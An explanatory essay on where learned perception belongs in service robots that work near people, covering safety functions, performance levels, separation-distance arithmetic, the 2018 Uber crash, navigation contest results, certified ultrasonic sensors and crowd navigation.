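# Machine Learning in Robots That Work Near People: Where Learned Perception Is Needed and Where Fixed Rules Suffice

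## How robots are kept from injuring people, and what certification asks

A service robot does useful work for people outside the production line, such as delivering medicines, sweeping a station or guiding visitors. Factories have used robots for decades, and for most of that time designers protected people with physical barriers, which *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes as the traditional solution. A service robot has no fence around it, so its designers must keep it from injuring people by other means. They must also enable it to interpret people's behavior well enough to be useful.

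Much of that understanding now comes from machine learning. Engineers train a program, often a neural network, on examples until its answers match them well enough, instead of writing rules. Software trained this way is called a learned component. An older method of preventing collisions, rule-based obstacle avoidance, uses no trained model. The robot measures distances and then stops, slows or steers according to an explicit calculation. The disagreement is over how far learned components may be involved in preventing injuries.

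### A supply robot in a hospital corridor

An invented but ordinary example is a wheeled robot that carries linen, meals and medicines along a hospital corridor, among staff, visitors, children and wheelchair users. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of robots in healthcare, describes delivery robots that avoid obstacles, talk to people and recognise patients' faces. The robot in this example has five jobs, and the consequences of failure differ greatly between them.

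A robot driving down a corridor must detect obstacles. If it fails to detect a person (a missed detection), it keeps driving as though the corridor were empty. The opposite error, stopping when nothing is there, mostly wastes time. The robot must also be able to stop, because it can injure even a person it has detected if its motor keeps turning.

A hospital robot that loses its place on the map takes medicines to the wrong ward, which a nurse can usually put right. But a robot that rolls over the edge of a staircase can land on someone. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested three service robots meant for public places, with safety and certification experts on the team. They sent a sweeping robot towards a stair edge, and it stopped when its laser scanner detected the drop.

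A robot working near people must yield to them as well as avoid hitting them. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) reports trials in a cluttered clinical corridor in which the robot avoided collision but did too little to anticipate the person coming the other way. This is usually only a nuisance, but a robot that stops in a narrow corridor can block a stretcher. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates this case with stretchers that fill the corridor and move at 3.0 metres per second, slightly faster than the robot's maximum of 2.85. The robot can't stop or outrun them, so it has to pull into a side room until they have passed.

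Finally, the robot must understand a spoken request. Memmesheimer and colleagues watched visitors talk to a library robot that used a large language model for dialogue. Background noise and an unstable network led to misunderstandings, and some conversations lost coherence. Nobody was at risk, because the robot stayed attached to its charging station throughout. When a robot can move, the danger depends on what it can do in response to a misheard sentence.

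### Safety functions and their grades

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. On the supply robot, the obvious one is stopping when a person is too close. As Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety*, a university course text, engineers define a safety function to include everything from the sensor through the logic to the device that acts, so the scanner and the brake are each only part of one.

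Designers have to specify a safety function in writing before they build it. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German Social Accident Insurance to the basic standard for safety-related machine controls, lists what the specification must contain. For the supply robot, the trigger might be any object nearer than the separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact, and the reaction might be to cut the drive and apply the brakes. The specification would also give the permitted response time, the behaviour on loss of power and the conditions for restarting.

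The reaction has to end in a safe state, a condition in which the robot no longer endangers anyone. For a wheeled robot this is usually standstill. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how heavily classical machine safety relies on the fact that an industrial arm or a driverless vehicle coasts or brakes to a harmless halt when its power is removed. The designer can therefore respond to any fault by switching the machine off, without devising a separate remedy for each. A walking humanoid, the paper's subject, falls over when it loses power, and the stretcher case shows that standstill is not always safe for wheeled robots either.

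ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably a safety function must work by performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the strictest. Designers set the required level based on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are near it and whether they could get out of the way. The DGUV guide treats a lack of room to escape as enough by itself to assume that people can scarcely avoid the harm, which matters for a wheelchair user in a narrow corridor.

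Designers calculate the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) to find the level they have achieved. A dangerous failure here is one that leaves the robot unable to stop when it should. Lundteigen gives the PFH range for each level, and the right-hand column of the table converts these ranges into hours of operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
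|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A hospital group with a hundred supply robots running day and night accumulates 876,000 robot-hours a year. It should expect nearly one dangerous failure a year at the weak end of PL d, and about one every eleven years at the strong end. Such a failure can injure someone only if they are in the robot's path before anyone notices the fault.

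The failure rate of the whole function is the sum of the rates of its parts. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the detection part contributes about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The safety controller adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ (2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module). Together they account for about 6 per cent of the failure rate PL e allows, leaving the rest for the switches that cut the power.

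A robot can also have useful protective behaviour that does not count in this calculation. Memmesheimer and colleagues examined a litter-collecting robot with a depth camera and a bumper. The camera detected most of the test objects and triggered avoidance, but it was not a safety-rated device, and only the bumper belonged to a safety function. Contact therefore had to be tolerable, so the team measured how hard the robot would press against a leg by driving it into force-measuring devices at 0.3 metres per second. Under remote control the robot went faster, and the impact exceeded the acceptable force. Ding and colleagues similarly gave their humanoid an extra stop based on lidar, a laser distance sensor, but deliberately left it out of the certified argument.

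### Broken parts, design errors and wrong answers

If the supply robot runs into a visitor, one possible cause is a broken part, such as a relay contact that has welded shut or a laser diode that has burned out. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer can test a batch and measure how many operations it takes for a tenth of them to fail. Calculations from such data usually assume a constant failure rate, and a draft ISO technical report on the method leaves it to users to verify that this assumption fits their system. Redundancy works well against random hardware failures because two relays seldom weld shut in the same hour.

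Another possible cause is a design error. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of two threads of a program that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Every copy of the software has this fault from the first day, so a second processor running the same program has it too. Engineers call such failures systematic, and only a change to the design, or to the way people work on it, removes them. Measured failure rates for parts don't help find them, so ISO 13849-1 handles systematic failures separately, through planning, review and testing during development.

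A robot can also miss a person when no hardware has failed and no programmer has made a mistake. The camera delivers a good picture and the processor carries out every multiplication correctly, but the neural network outputs "no person". Perhaps a visitor was bending over a wheelchair with a coat over her head, and few pictures in the training data looked like that. There is no faulty line of code to correct. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the way engineers build learned components, using a set of example data in place of the detailed specification against which an assessor would normally check a program. Assessors can't test every possible input either, because a single high-definition colour image consists of more than six million numbers.

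*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats such errors as random, giving a learned sign detector a constant probability of a miss per image, much like a relay's failure rate. The paper also acknowledges the weakness of this assumption. The network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same mistake, and in the worst case the detector misses the sign in every image of a sequence. If a detector missed a person in one image out of a hundred and the misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But images taken in quick succession show almost the same view of the person, so whatever caused a miss in one will probably cause a miss in the others.

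Khlaaf rejects any use of hardware reliability methods for learned models, partly because she considers such models non-deterministic. That is not true of every network, as the sign detector shows, but her main objection does not depend on it. A PFH figure describes how often parts break, so a computer could meet PL d as hardware while running a network that misses one wheelchair user in fifty. Work on self-driving cars therefore treats hardware failures and errors in learned software separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates hardware failures from databases of component failure rates, and relies on the design of the whole system to cover uncertainty in the learned software.

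### Detecting that something is there, and recognising what it is

A laser scanner sends out light and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. An ultrasonic sensor does the same with sound, and a bumper closes a switch on contact. None of these devices can distinguish a visitor from a linen bag, but the robot does not need that distinction to stop, since it should not hit either one.

Presence detection also fails for largely physical reasons, and engineers can test for the worst case. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe the standard test pieces for safety scanners, which include cylinders and cones the size of bodies and limbs. Some are in a black material that returns only 1.8 per cent of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. A scanner that detects these at the required distance should have little trouble detecting a nurse's white tunic. A retro-reflective test piece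 covers the other extreme, where too much light comes back.

Recognising what an object is takes more than detecting that something is there. To give children a wider berth, or to address the person in a wheelchair rather than the one pushing it, a robot has to classify what it senses, and the software for this is usually learned. Learned perception means a learned component that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "this is a person". Paterson and colleagues describe a typical detector with two stages, one that draws a box around each object in the image and one that labels the box. The detector can miss the object, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. No test object does for "person" what the black cylinder does for simple detection, because clothing, posture, lighting and partial obstruction combine in too many ways for one object to represent the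 hardest case.

### Certification and the assurance case

Certification is a formal finding that a product meets a standard or legal requirement. An independent body often makes this finding, but not always. Lundteigen describes the European practice for machinery, in which the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and may bring in an outside assessor. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, outside assessors typically study the design documents or source code and then experiment on the machine.

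Certification works only as well as its requirements fit the situation. Most existing tests come from industry and assume healthy, working-age adults who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace. Those assumptions don't hold for a child visiting her grandmother. Memmesheimer and colleagues found no suitable test pieces for children, so they made their own, including a cloth-covered cylinder 50 centimetres high and 30 centimetres across to represent a squatting five-year-old.

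In an assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, the author makes a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For the supply robot, the top claim might be that it does not injure people when moving at walking speed in this hospital's corridors. The smaller claims would be that the scanner detects anyone in the robot's path, that the brakes stop a full load in time, and that no fault in the speech software can block or delay the stop. Test records and calculations would support each of these. The argument holds only for the stated operating conditions: the places, people, lighting, speeds and tasks for which the author claims safety. If those conditions don't include a ramp, the argument doesn't cover the robot's use on one.

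The assurance case suits new technology because it does not depend on an existing list of requirements. It is also harder to assess, because the assessor has to judge whether the argument is sound as well as whether each item is present. In practice, assurance cases and lists of requirements overlap, and Paterson and colleagues note that standards or regulations already require a safety case in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control.

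### Where learning may sit

Engineers have proposed four designs for such a robot, which differ in where they allow learning. The most cautious keeps learned components out of the safety layer, a simple, verified, rule-based part of the robot that can override the rest. In 2012, Woodman and colleagues tested a system of this type in simulation, with a separate program that stopped the robot's controller from carrying out unsafe operations, and they noted how hard neural networks are to analyse for safety. A second design keeps the safety layer in charge but lets it exchange information with the learned components, so that when a learned detector identifies a child ahead, for example, the layer can make the robot keep a larger distance. A third uses learning within the safety function itself. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot arm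 that slows or stops based on the output of a learned 3D monitor, which replaces the usual flat laser scan, with the arm's built-in collision stop as a backup. The boldest design uses one learned model to control everything from camera image to wheel speed, and assessors would judge the robot as a whole. Supporters of these designs disagree about how much fixed rules can detect, whether anyone can show that a learned component errs rarely enough, whether a robot's interactions with people can be kept separate from its safety, and what a certifier should accept as proof.

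## The case for obstacle avoidance without learning

The case for keeping learned components out of collision avoidance rests on how little information a robot needs to stop in time. It needs only the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing, not what the object is. A sensor can measure distance directly, and a few lines of arithmetic then turn distance and speed into a command to brake. An assessor can check those lines completely. A trained model between the sensor and the brake would add failures that nobody can fully test for, while providing information that braking does not require.

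No single author has set out this position, and the people who hold it have mostly stated parts of it. In *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed learned navigation and compared it with classical methods, which engineers write by hand without a trained model. They judged that most classical methods were already good at reaching a goal without collisions, while systems trained to go straight from sensor readings to motor commands typically offered no safety guarantee, and the cause of a collision could remain unclear. Singletary, who heads the company 3Laws Robotics, argues in *The Real Barrier to Trusting Robots?* that no robot will ever have a perfect view of its surroundings, so designers should aim for control that stays safe when the view is incomplete.

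This position is compatible with using learning elsewhere in the robot. Xiao, Liu and their co-authors expected learning to help robots move among people, where good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula.

### From a measured distance to a stop

The laser scanner on a supply robot usually sweeps its beam through one horizontal plane at about leg height and measures the distance at each angle. The designer stores a protective zone in the scanner, which is an area of floor ahead of the robot defined by a limit distance for each angle. If any reading in a sweep is shorter than the limit for its angle, the scanner switches off its output, the drive loses power and the brakes engage. A safety-rated scanner also tests itself and switches off its output when it finds a fault, so a detected fault also stops the robot.

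The zone has to be long enough for the robot to come to rest before contact, even if the person keeps walking towards it. Its minimum length is the separation distance, S. ISO set out a sum of this kind in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for robot arms that share a workspace with people, and the same reasoning works for a vehicle:

S = P × (T + V/a) + V × T + V²/(2a) + C

Here P is the person's walking speed, V is the robot's speed, and T is the reaction time between an object entering the zone and the brakes engaging. The robot's deceleration is a, and C is a fixed allowance. Suppose the supply robot travels at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops half a second after the brakes engage. ISO usually assumes that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second.

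| Term | What it covers | Supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| P × (T + V/a) | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| V × T | Distance the robot travels before the brakes engage | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| V²/(2a) | Braking distance | 1.0 ÷ 4 = 0.25 m |
| C | Allowance for measurement error and for parts of the body closer than the point measured | 0.20 m |
| S | Separation distance | 1.77 m |

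The person's walking accounts for more than 60 per cent of the total, so halving the robot's speed to 0.5 metres per second does not halve the distance. The robot still needs about 1.08 metres.

Designers usually store several zones, and the robot switches between them according to its measured wheel speed. They often add an outer zone in which an object makes the robot slow down instead of stopping. The same arithmetic gives its size. To drop from 1.0 to 0.5 metres per second, the supply robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.25 seconds to brake. In that time the robot and a person walking towards it close the gap by another 1.11 metres. The outer zone should therefore begin about 2.9 metres ahead if the robot is to finish slowing before the person reaches the 1.77-metre line. Once it has slowed, the shorter zone applies, and the robot can creep past someone standing 1.2 metres away, for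 whom it would have had to stop at full speed.

An assessor can check all this completely because S rises steadily with the robot's speed. If a zone is long enough at 1.0 metre per second, it is also long enough at every lower speed, so one calculation covers all those cases. A neural network that labels camera images can't be checked this way, because a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one. Computer scientists have also written mathematical proofs for obstacle-avoidance programs that use fixed rules.

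The calculation gives the wrong distance if its assumptions are wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking rate to 1 metre per second squared, the supply robot needs 2.82 metres to stop instead of 1.77. If a child runs towards it at 3 metres per second, it needs 2.75 metres. A zone designed with the original figures would be about a metre too short in either case, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. But both assumptions are written down as single numbers, whereas the corresponding assumptions in a trained network are scattered through its training data. A hospital's safety officer can therefore ask what braking rate the designer used, test the robot on a freshly mopped floor and demand a longer zone or a lower speed.

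### The cost of treating every object as a person

The worked example assumes that whatever the scanner detects might walk towards the robot. For a wall, which does not move, the supply robot travelling at 1.0 metre per second needs only 0.65 metres: 0.20 to react, 0.25 to brake and 0.20 in allowances. At every speed, the robot needs much less distance for a wall than for a person.

| Robot speed | Distance needed if the object may be a walking person | Distance needed if the object is a fixed wall |
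|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.79 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.08 m | 0.36 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.77 m | 0.65 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.58 m | 1.06 m |

With one metre of clear floor ahead, the robot may travel at 0.43 metres per second if the object could be a person, and at 1.43 if it is certainly a wall. If the object could be a person, the robot may not move forward at all when closer than 0.52 metres, because a person could cover most of that gap before the brakes engaged. A robot that always followed this rule could never drive up to a shelf to unload. Singletary describes the same difficulty across the industry, where designers commonly treat every measured point as though it were heading for the robot at maximum speed. He says this severely limits how fast a robot can move near walls and objects, and how close it can get to them.

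The best argument for leaving classification out of the stopping rule is probably that a wrong label can cause a collision. Designers are tempted to classify objects because a robot that could reliably identify walls could use the shorter zone near them and get more work done. But suppose a learned component mistakes a woman standing against a wall for part of the wall. The robot comes within 0.65 metres of her at full speed, and at that moment she steps forward. They collide about a quarter of a second later, with the robot still moving at 0.9 metres per second. A rule that treats everything as a possible person can't fail in this way because it doesn't depend on labels, which is an advantage even over a classifier that is right nearly all the time.

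Singletary proposes to recover some of the lost speed by tracking how objects move instead of identifying them. His software estimates a range of possible velocities for each point from successive measurements, and the robot keeps a distance that is safe for that range. A wall that has not moved for a minute gets a narrower range than a rolling trolley. The method is attractive because it uses only geometric measurements. However, a person standing still gives the same readings as a wall until she moves, so the range must always allow for her to start walking. Singletary gives no measurements of how much distance the method saves with that allowance.

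### Tempe, 2018: when avoidance depended on labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second). A car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about 30 metres.

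The software used those seconds badly because its prediction of her movement depended on how it classified her. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and it switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to calculate that she was crossing towards the car's lane. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not provided for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

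The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response because they were worried about false alarms. The car began to slow about 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Supporters of rule-based avoidance stress that the measurements of her position were good enough throughout. Software that tracked her as a moving object, however it classified her, would have kept the history of her positions and could have predicted her path much earlier. That history would also have been lost if engineers had written the classification rules by hand, so the crash is stronger evidence against making avoidance depend on labels than against machine learning as such. Uber could not simply have used the supply robot's rule, which is practical for a hospital robot because it moves at walking pace. At 20 metres per second the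 protective zone would be tens of metres long, and a car that stopped for anything near the road within that distance would hardly move in a city.

The investigators also found causes unrelated to perception. They concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. They also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The crash is good evidence that unstable labels can make obstacle avoidance fail, but because so many other factors were involved, it is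 poor evidence of how often this happens.

### Whether learned avoidance performs better

Another part of the argument is that learning would do little to improve obstacle avoidance. Researchers can test this by running learned and classical systems through the same obstacles and counting the collisions.

Xiao and colleagues surveyed the evidence as of 2020, covering 74 papers in which a learned component moved a real or simulated robot. Of these, 46 dealt with the classical problem of reaching a destination without hitting anything, and only eight of those showed an improvement over classical methods. In the other 38, robots reached their goals in fairly simple settings, such as among sparse obstacles or in the same surroundings as in training, and most of these papers made no comparison with a classical system.

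Even the eight need some care. One team tuned its learned planner before comparing it with a classical planner but made no similar effort to tune the classical one. In other cases, the learned component only adjusted the settings of a classical planner, which still did the avoiding. However, a missing comparison doesn't prove that the learned system would have lost. The survey shows that few researchers had made the case for learned avoidance by 2020, but it doesn't show that the case was false.

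Later evidence comes from the Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, an annual contest in which teams write software for the same small wheeled robot. The robot has a single-plane laser scanner and a top speed of 2 metres per second. Teams qualify in simulation and then run their software on real robots in three courses that the organisers build from cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance on either side of the robot. A run fails if the robot collides or does not reach the goal. Each team's best three runs on each course count, so a perfect score is nine successful runs.

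| Year | Winner of the physical final | Winner's method | Winner's successful runs | Other finalists' successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | LiCS-KI | Neural network trained to imitate a classical planner | 6 of 9 | 5, 5 and 0 |
| 2025 | RRSL | Fuzzy logic, no neural network | 7 of 9 | 3, 1 and 1 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT | Geometric search for gaps, with fuzzy logic setting the speed | 7 of 9 | 5, 3 and 0 |

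The 2024 result is the best evidence against the classical position. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2024) reports that it was the first physical win for end-to-end learning, in which one trained network turns sensor readings into speeds. The network completed all ten of its runs on the first two courses, averaging 30 and 35 seconds, against 72 and 89 for the runner-up, which used a classical planner.

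But classical engineering contributed a good deal to the win. The team had trained the network on recordings of the 2023 winner, a classical system, with random noise added to the controls so that the network would also learn to recover from small errors. The network outscored that system in simulation, though the two never competed in the same physical final. For the real robot, the team added a plain geometric check that made the robot slow down, turn on the spot or back away if any obstacle lay in the area it was about to sweep through. On the hardest course, the network failed all five runs. Another finalist, AIMS, used a classical method and completed that course three times, though slowly.

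All four systems that ran in the 2025 finals were classical and used no learning, according to the report of the same title by Xiao, Xu and colleagues. The winner used fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with graded terms such as "fairly near" and blending their outputs into a speed. LiCS-KI had qualified again with a learned system, but its team member was ill and could not compete, so the finals did not compare the two approaches.

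In 2026 all four finalists again used classical methods. In the 2026 edition of *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the precision that such tight courses require. They consider classical systems more robust there, easier to explain, verify and debug, and above all easier to tune. Xuesu Xiao and Peter Stone organise the contest and co-wrote the 2020 survey, so the two sources are not independent. But both have also published learned navigation methods, so they are unlikely to be simply prejudiced against learning.

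The organisers' labels overstate the difference between tuning and learning. The 2025 winners used automatic optimisation to adjust the shapes of their fuzzy rules, with another planner as the benchmark. This resembles training on data, but it produced a small set of curves that an engineer can plot and inspect. For an assessor, having few adjustable parts matters more than how they were set.

All three winners also let a simple distance check override the main planner. The 2025 team needed one because its original fuzzy controller could not command a stop, even when a collision was imminent. The team added a "safety bubble" ahead of the robot, which stopped and reversed if an obstacle was inside the bubble. The 2026 winner monitored an area in front of the robot that varied with speed. When an obstacle entered this area, the controller suppressed forward motion and turned the robot towards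 the side with more room. These areas work much like the protective zones of a supply robot, although they are not certified.

Classical avoidance is still not a solved problem. In the 2026 final, the organisers required each team to make one run on each course before adjusting anything, and only one of those 12 runs succeeded. Across all listed attempts, the four finalists succeeded in 17 of 72 runs. The winner took on average about five times as long as a person steering the robot by remote control. Chance also affected the ranking, as radio interference left the second-placed team unable to connect to its robot for most of its session on the last course, where it recorded no successful run.

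The contest also differs from a test of a supply robot's safety, because the finals measure how well a robot squeezes through gaps between stationary objects. A robot with a few centimetres of clearance can't keep 1.77 metres from every object, so the protective-zone rule would have stopped every entrant at the start. Failures among cardboard boxes are evidence against the claim that classical methods can take a robot anywhere, but they don't show that a protective zone fails to stop a robot in front of a person.

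Both approaches have done poorly with moving obstacles. The 2025 organisers placed six to ten small robots at the end of each course, each with a cylinder on top because the laser scanner could not otherwise detect it. Most runs ended before reaching these robots. In a separate simulated test with moving obstacles, the learned LiCS-KI system had the highest score, 0.1125, just ahead of a classical system with 0.1042. RRSL, the eventual winner among the boxes, scored 0.0001. The scores are low mainly because most teams had not designed for moving obstacles. The organisers have since decided to concentrate on static courses.

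Learned systems continue to improve in simulation. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) tested a learned navigation policy on the contest's 300 public maps. The policy reached the goal on 86.33 per cent of them and collided on 3.00 per cent, or nine maps. On about thirty others, the robot neither crashed nor arrived. An earlier system, DRL-DCLP, collided on 6.67 per cent under the same limits. The policy's overall score was 0.4313 out of a possible 0.5. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 0.4975 in the qualifying round, but on different maps, so the comparison is only rough. Among the baseline systems that the contest organisers supply, however, two learned planners rank ahead of the standard classical ones. A well-built learned planner can evidently beat an ordinary classical planner, and in 2024 one beat every classical entry in the contest, but classical entries won the finals of 2025 and 2026.

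A learned planner might therefore be worth having on the supply robot for its speed through a cluttered ward, but these results give no reason to let it replace the check that stops the robot. Nine collisions in 300 runs would be unacceptable for a safety function, even if the result is respectable in research. The LiCS-KI team, whose learned system was the most successful, reached the same practical conclusion when it moved from simulation to real obstacles.

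### Certified sensors that measure in three dimensions

A common objection to obstacle avoidance without learning is that fixed rules work only on what the sensor measures, and a single-plane scanner measures only a thin slice of the room. Cameras with learned perception cover much more. Sensor manufacturers have begun to address this limitation with safety-certified devices that measure distance in three dimensions.

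The Norwegian company Sonair makes one of them, an ultrasonic sensor called ADAR. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), it covers 180 degrees both horizontally and vertically, with a range of 5 metres for the safety function. It locates objects by beamforming, a calculation that has long been used in sonar and medical ultrasound and needs no training data. An echo reaches the sensor's elements at slightly different times, and the sensor calculates the object's direction from those differences and its distance from the total delay. With the supply robot's brakes and reaction time, a range of 5 metres would be enough for speeds up to about 2.7 metres per second, well above walking pace.

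Sonair had expected certification by the end of 2025 and obtained it in June 2026. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates the sensor for PL d and defines its safety function as detecting persons, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone, and putting the machine into a safe state. This definition treats people and objects alike, as the classical position recommends, and the certificate mentions no trained model. Sonair claims to have the first certified ultrasonic sensor, but the claim should be limited to three-dimensional sensors, since Pepperl+Fuchs' *Ultrasonic Sensor System USi®-safety in Accordance with Category 3 PL d* describes another ultrasonic safety system with the same performance level.

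The certificate gives predicted failure rates, which is the kind of evidence such a device allows. The sensor's electronics should have 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours, and its self-tests should detect 2,801 of them and stop the robot. The remaining 150 give a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, near the lowest failure rate in the PL d range. For the hospital group with a hundred supply robots running day and night, each with one sensor, the expected result is two or three detected failures a year and one undetected failure about every seven and a half years.

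Like any PFH figure, this rate leaves out the chance that a working sensor misses a person. Separate detection tests address that chance, but the existing ones did not suit an ultrasonic sensor. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Wessling (2026), in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, that the usual standard for protective sensors describes test objects in optical terms. Whether an ultrasonic sensor detects an object depends on how well the object reflects sound and how large it appears from the sensor's position. Sonair had to restate the tests for sound, with the help of a newer standard not tied to a particular technology.

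Sandven is selling a product, so his claims about its advantages over laser scanners need independent confirmation. He concedes that the flat laser scanner remains the default for protecting people and does that job. He also says ultrasound helps most where dust, glare, glass or poor lighting interfere with optical sensors. Glass doors and bright windows are common in hospitals, and a sensor that can detect obstacles there by measuring echoes would remove one practical reason for using a learned camera system to decide when to stop.

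## The case for learning in human interaction

A robot needs some idea of how people will respond to find its way through a group, even though it can stop in front of them without knowing anything about them. Engineers who prefer to keep learned components out of collision avoidance therefore often want them for dealing with people, as Xiao and colleagues did. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) similarly explain in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* that classical planners avoid collisions reliably but often lack the understanding of intentions and social norms that a robot needs among people.

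Mistakes in this part of the job are also usually less serious, although some can injure people. If the supply robot misjudges where a visitor is heading but its stopping rule works, the result is an awkward pause. A component that is right nine times out of ten would be too unreliable to decide when to stop, but it could still help a lot in choosing which side to pass on.

### The frozen robot problem

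In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a fault in a common type of planner, the program that chooses a robot's path. This type of planner predicts where each person may go, treats those places as blocked and looks for a route through the rest. In a dense enough crowd it finds no route through, so the robot stops or makes a needless detour where a person would have kept walking.

One cause is that uncertainty about a person's position grows the further ahead the planner predicts. Suppose the supply robot is 0.6 metres wide and a visitor is walking towards it down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide. She takes up half a metre, and the planner allows for her drifting to either side at up to 0.3 metres per second. One second ahead, the strip she might occupy is 1.1 metres wide, and the robot can still fit past her. Two seconds ahead, the strip is 1.7 metres wide, which leaves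 0.35 metres on each side, too little for the robot to pass.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that the robot can freeze even if it knows every person's path exactly, so better prediction, which several research groups tried, cannot fully solve the problem. Two nurses walking side by side might take up 1.4 metres of the same corridor, leaving half a metre on either side. The robot would have no way through, even with perfect prediction. The floor area is fixed and each additional path uses up some of it, so the robot's best remaining route gets worse without limit as the crowd grows. Accurate prediction only lets the robot cope with a denser crowd before it freezes.

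Real nurses would see the robot coming, and one would drop behind the other. The planner can't find this solution because it treats the nurses' paths as fixed before it chooses the robot's. People get through crowds by each giving up a little room and counting on the others to do the same, which opens new gaps as they walk.

A programmer could simply assume that everyone will get out of the robot's way. Trautman rejects this because the robot would then behave as if it controlled the crowd, which is dangerous for anyone who has not noticed it. He instead predicts all the paths together, including the robot's. The calculation starts with a separate forecast for each walker and then lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two walkers too close. For each pair, at each moment, it multiplies the probability by

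1 − α × exp(−d²/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room walkers keep, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, the probability is multiplied by 0.01 when the two touch, by 0.40 when they are h apart and by 0.99 when they are 3h apart. The robot takes the first step of the most probable combination, observes what people do and calculates again. If a visitor keeps approaching without making room, the new observations outweigh the assumption that she will cooperate, and the robot goes around her.

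### A trial in a university cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, while overhead cameras tracked the people around it. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the team counted such runs as unsafe.

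| Planner | Expects people to cooperate | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative, with learned destinations | No | 80 of 126 (63%) |
| Cooperative, with one assumed destination per person | Yes | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Cooperative, with learned destinations | Yes | 21 of 108 (19%) |
| Reactive: drives straight ahead, slows or stops | No | None, by design |

The non-cooperative planner often routed the robot along the walls to keep clear of everyone, but the robot did not steer precisely enough to follow those routes. Expecting people to cooperate made a larger difference than predicting each person's movements better.

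The reactive planner is closest to the protective-zone rule. It looked half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the highest speed it calculated to be safe. It caused no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward entirely. The cooperative planner kept moving in denser crowds, but an operator had to intervene in about one run in five. A hospital would want the first planner's safety record and the second's ability to make progress, which is a good argument for using separate programs for safety and progress.

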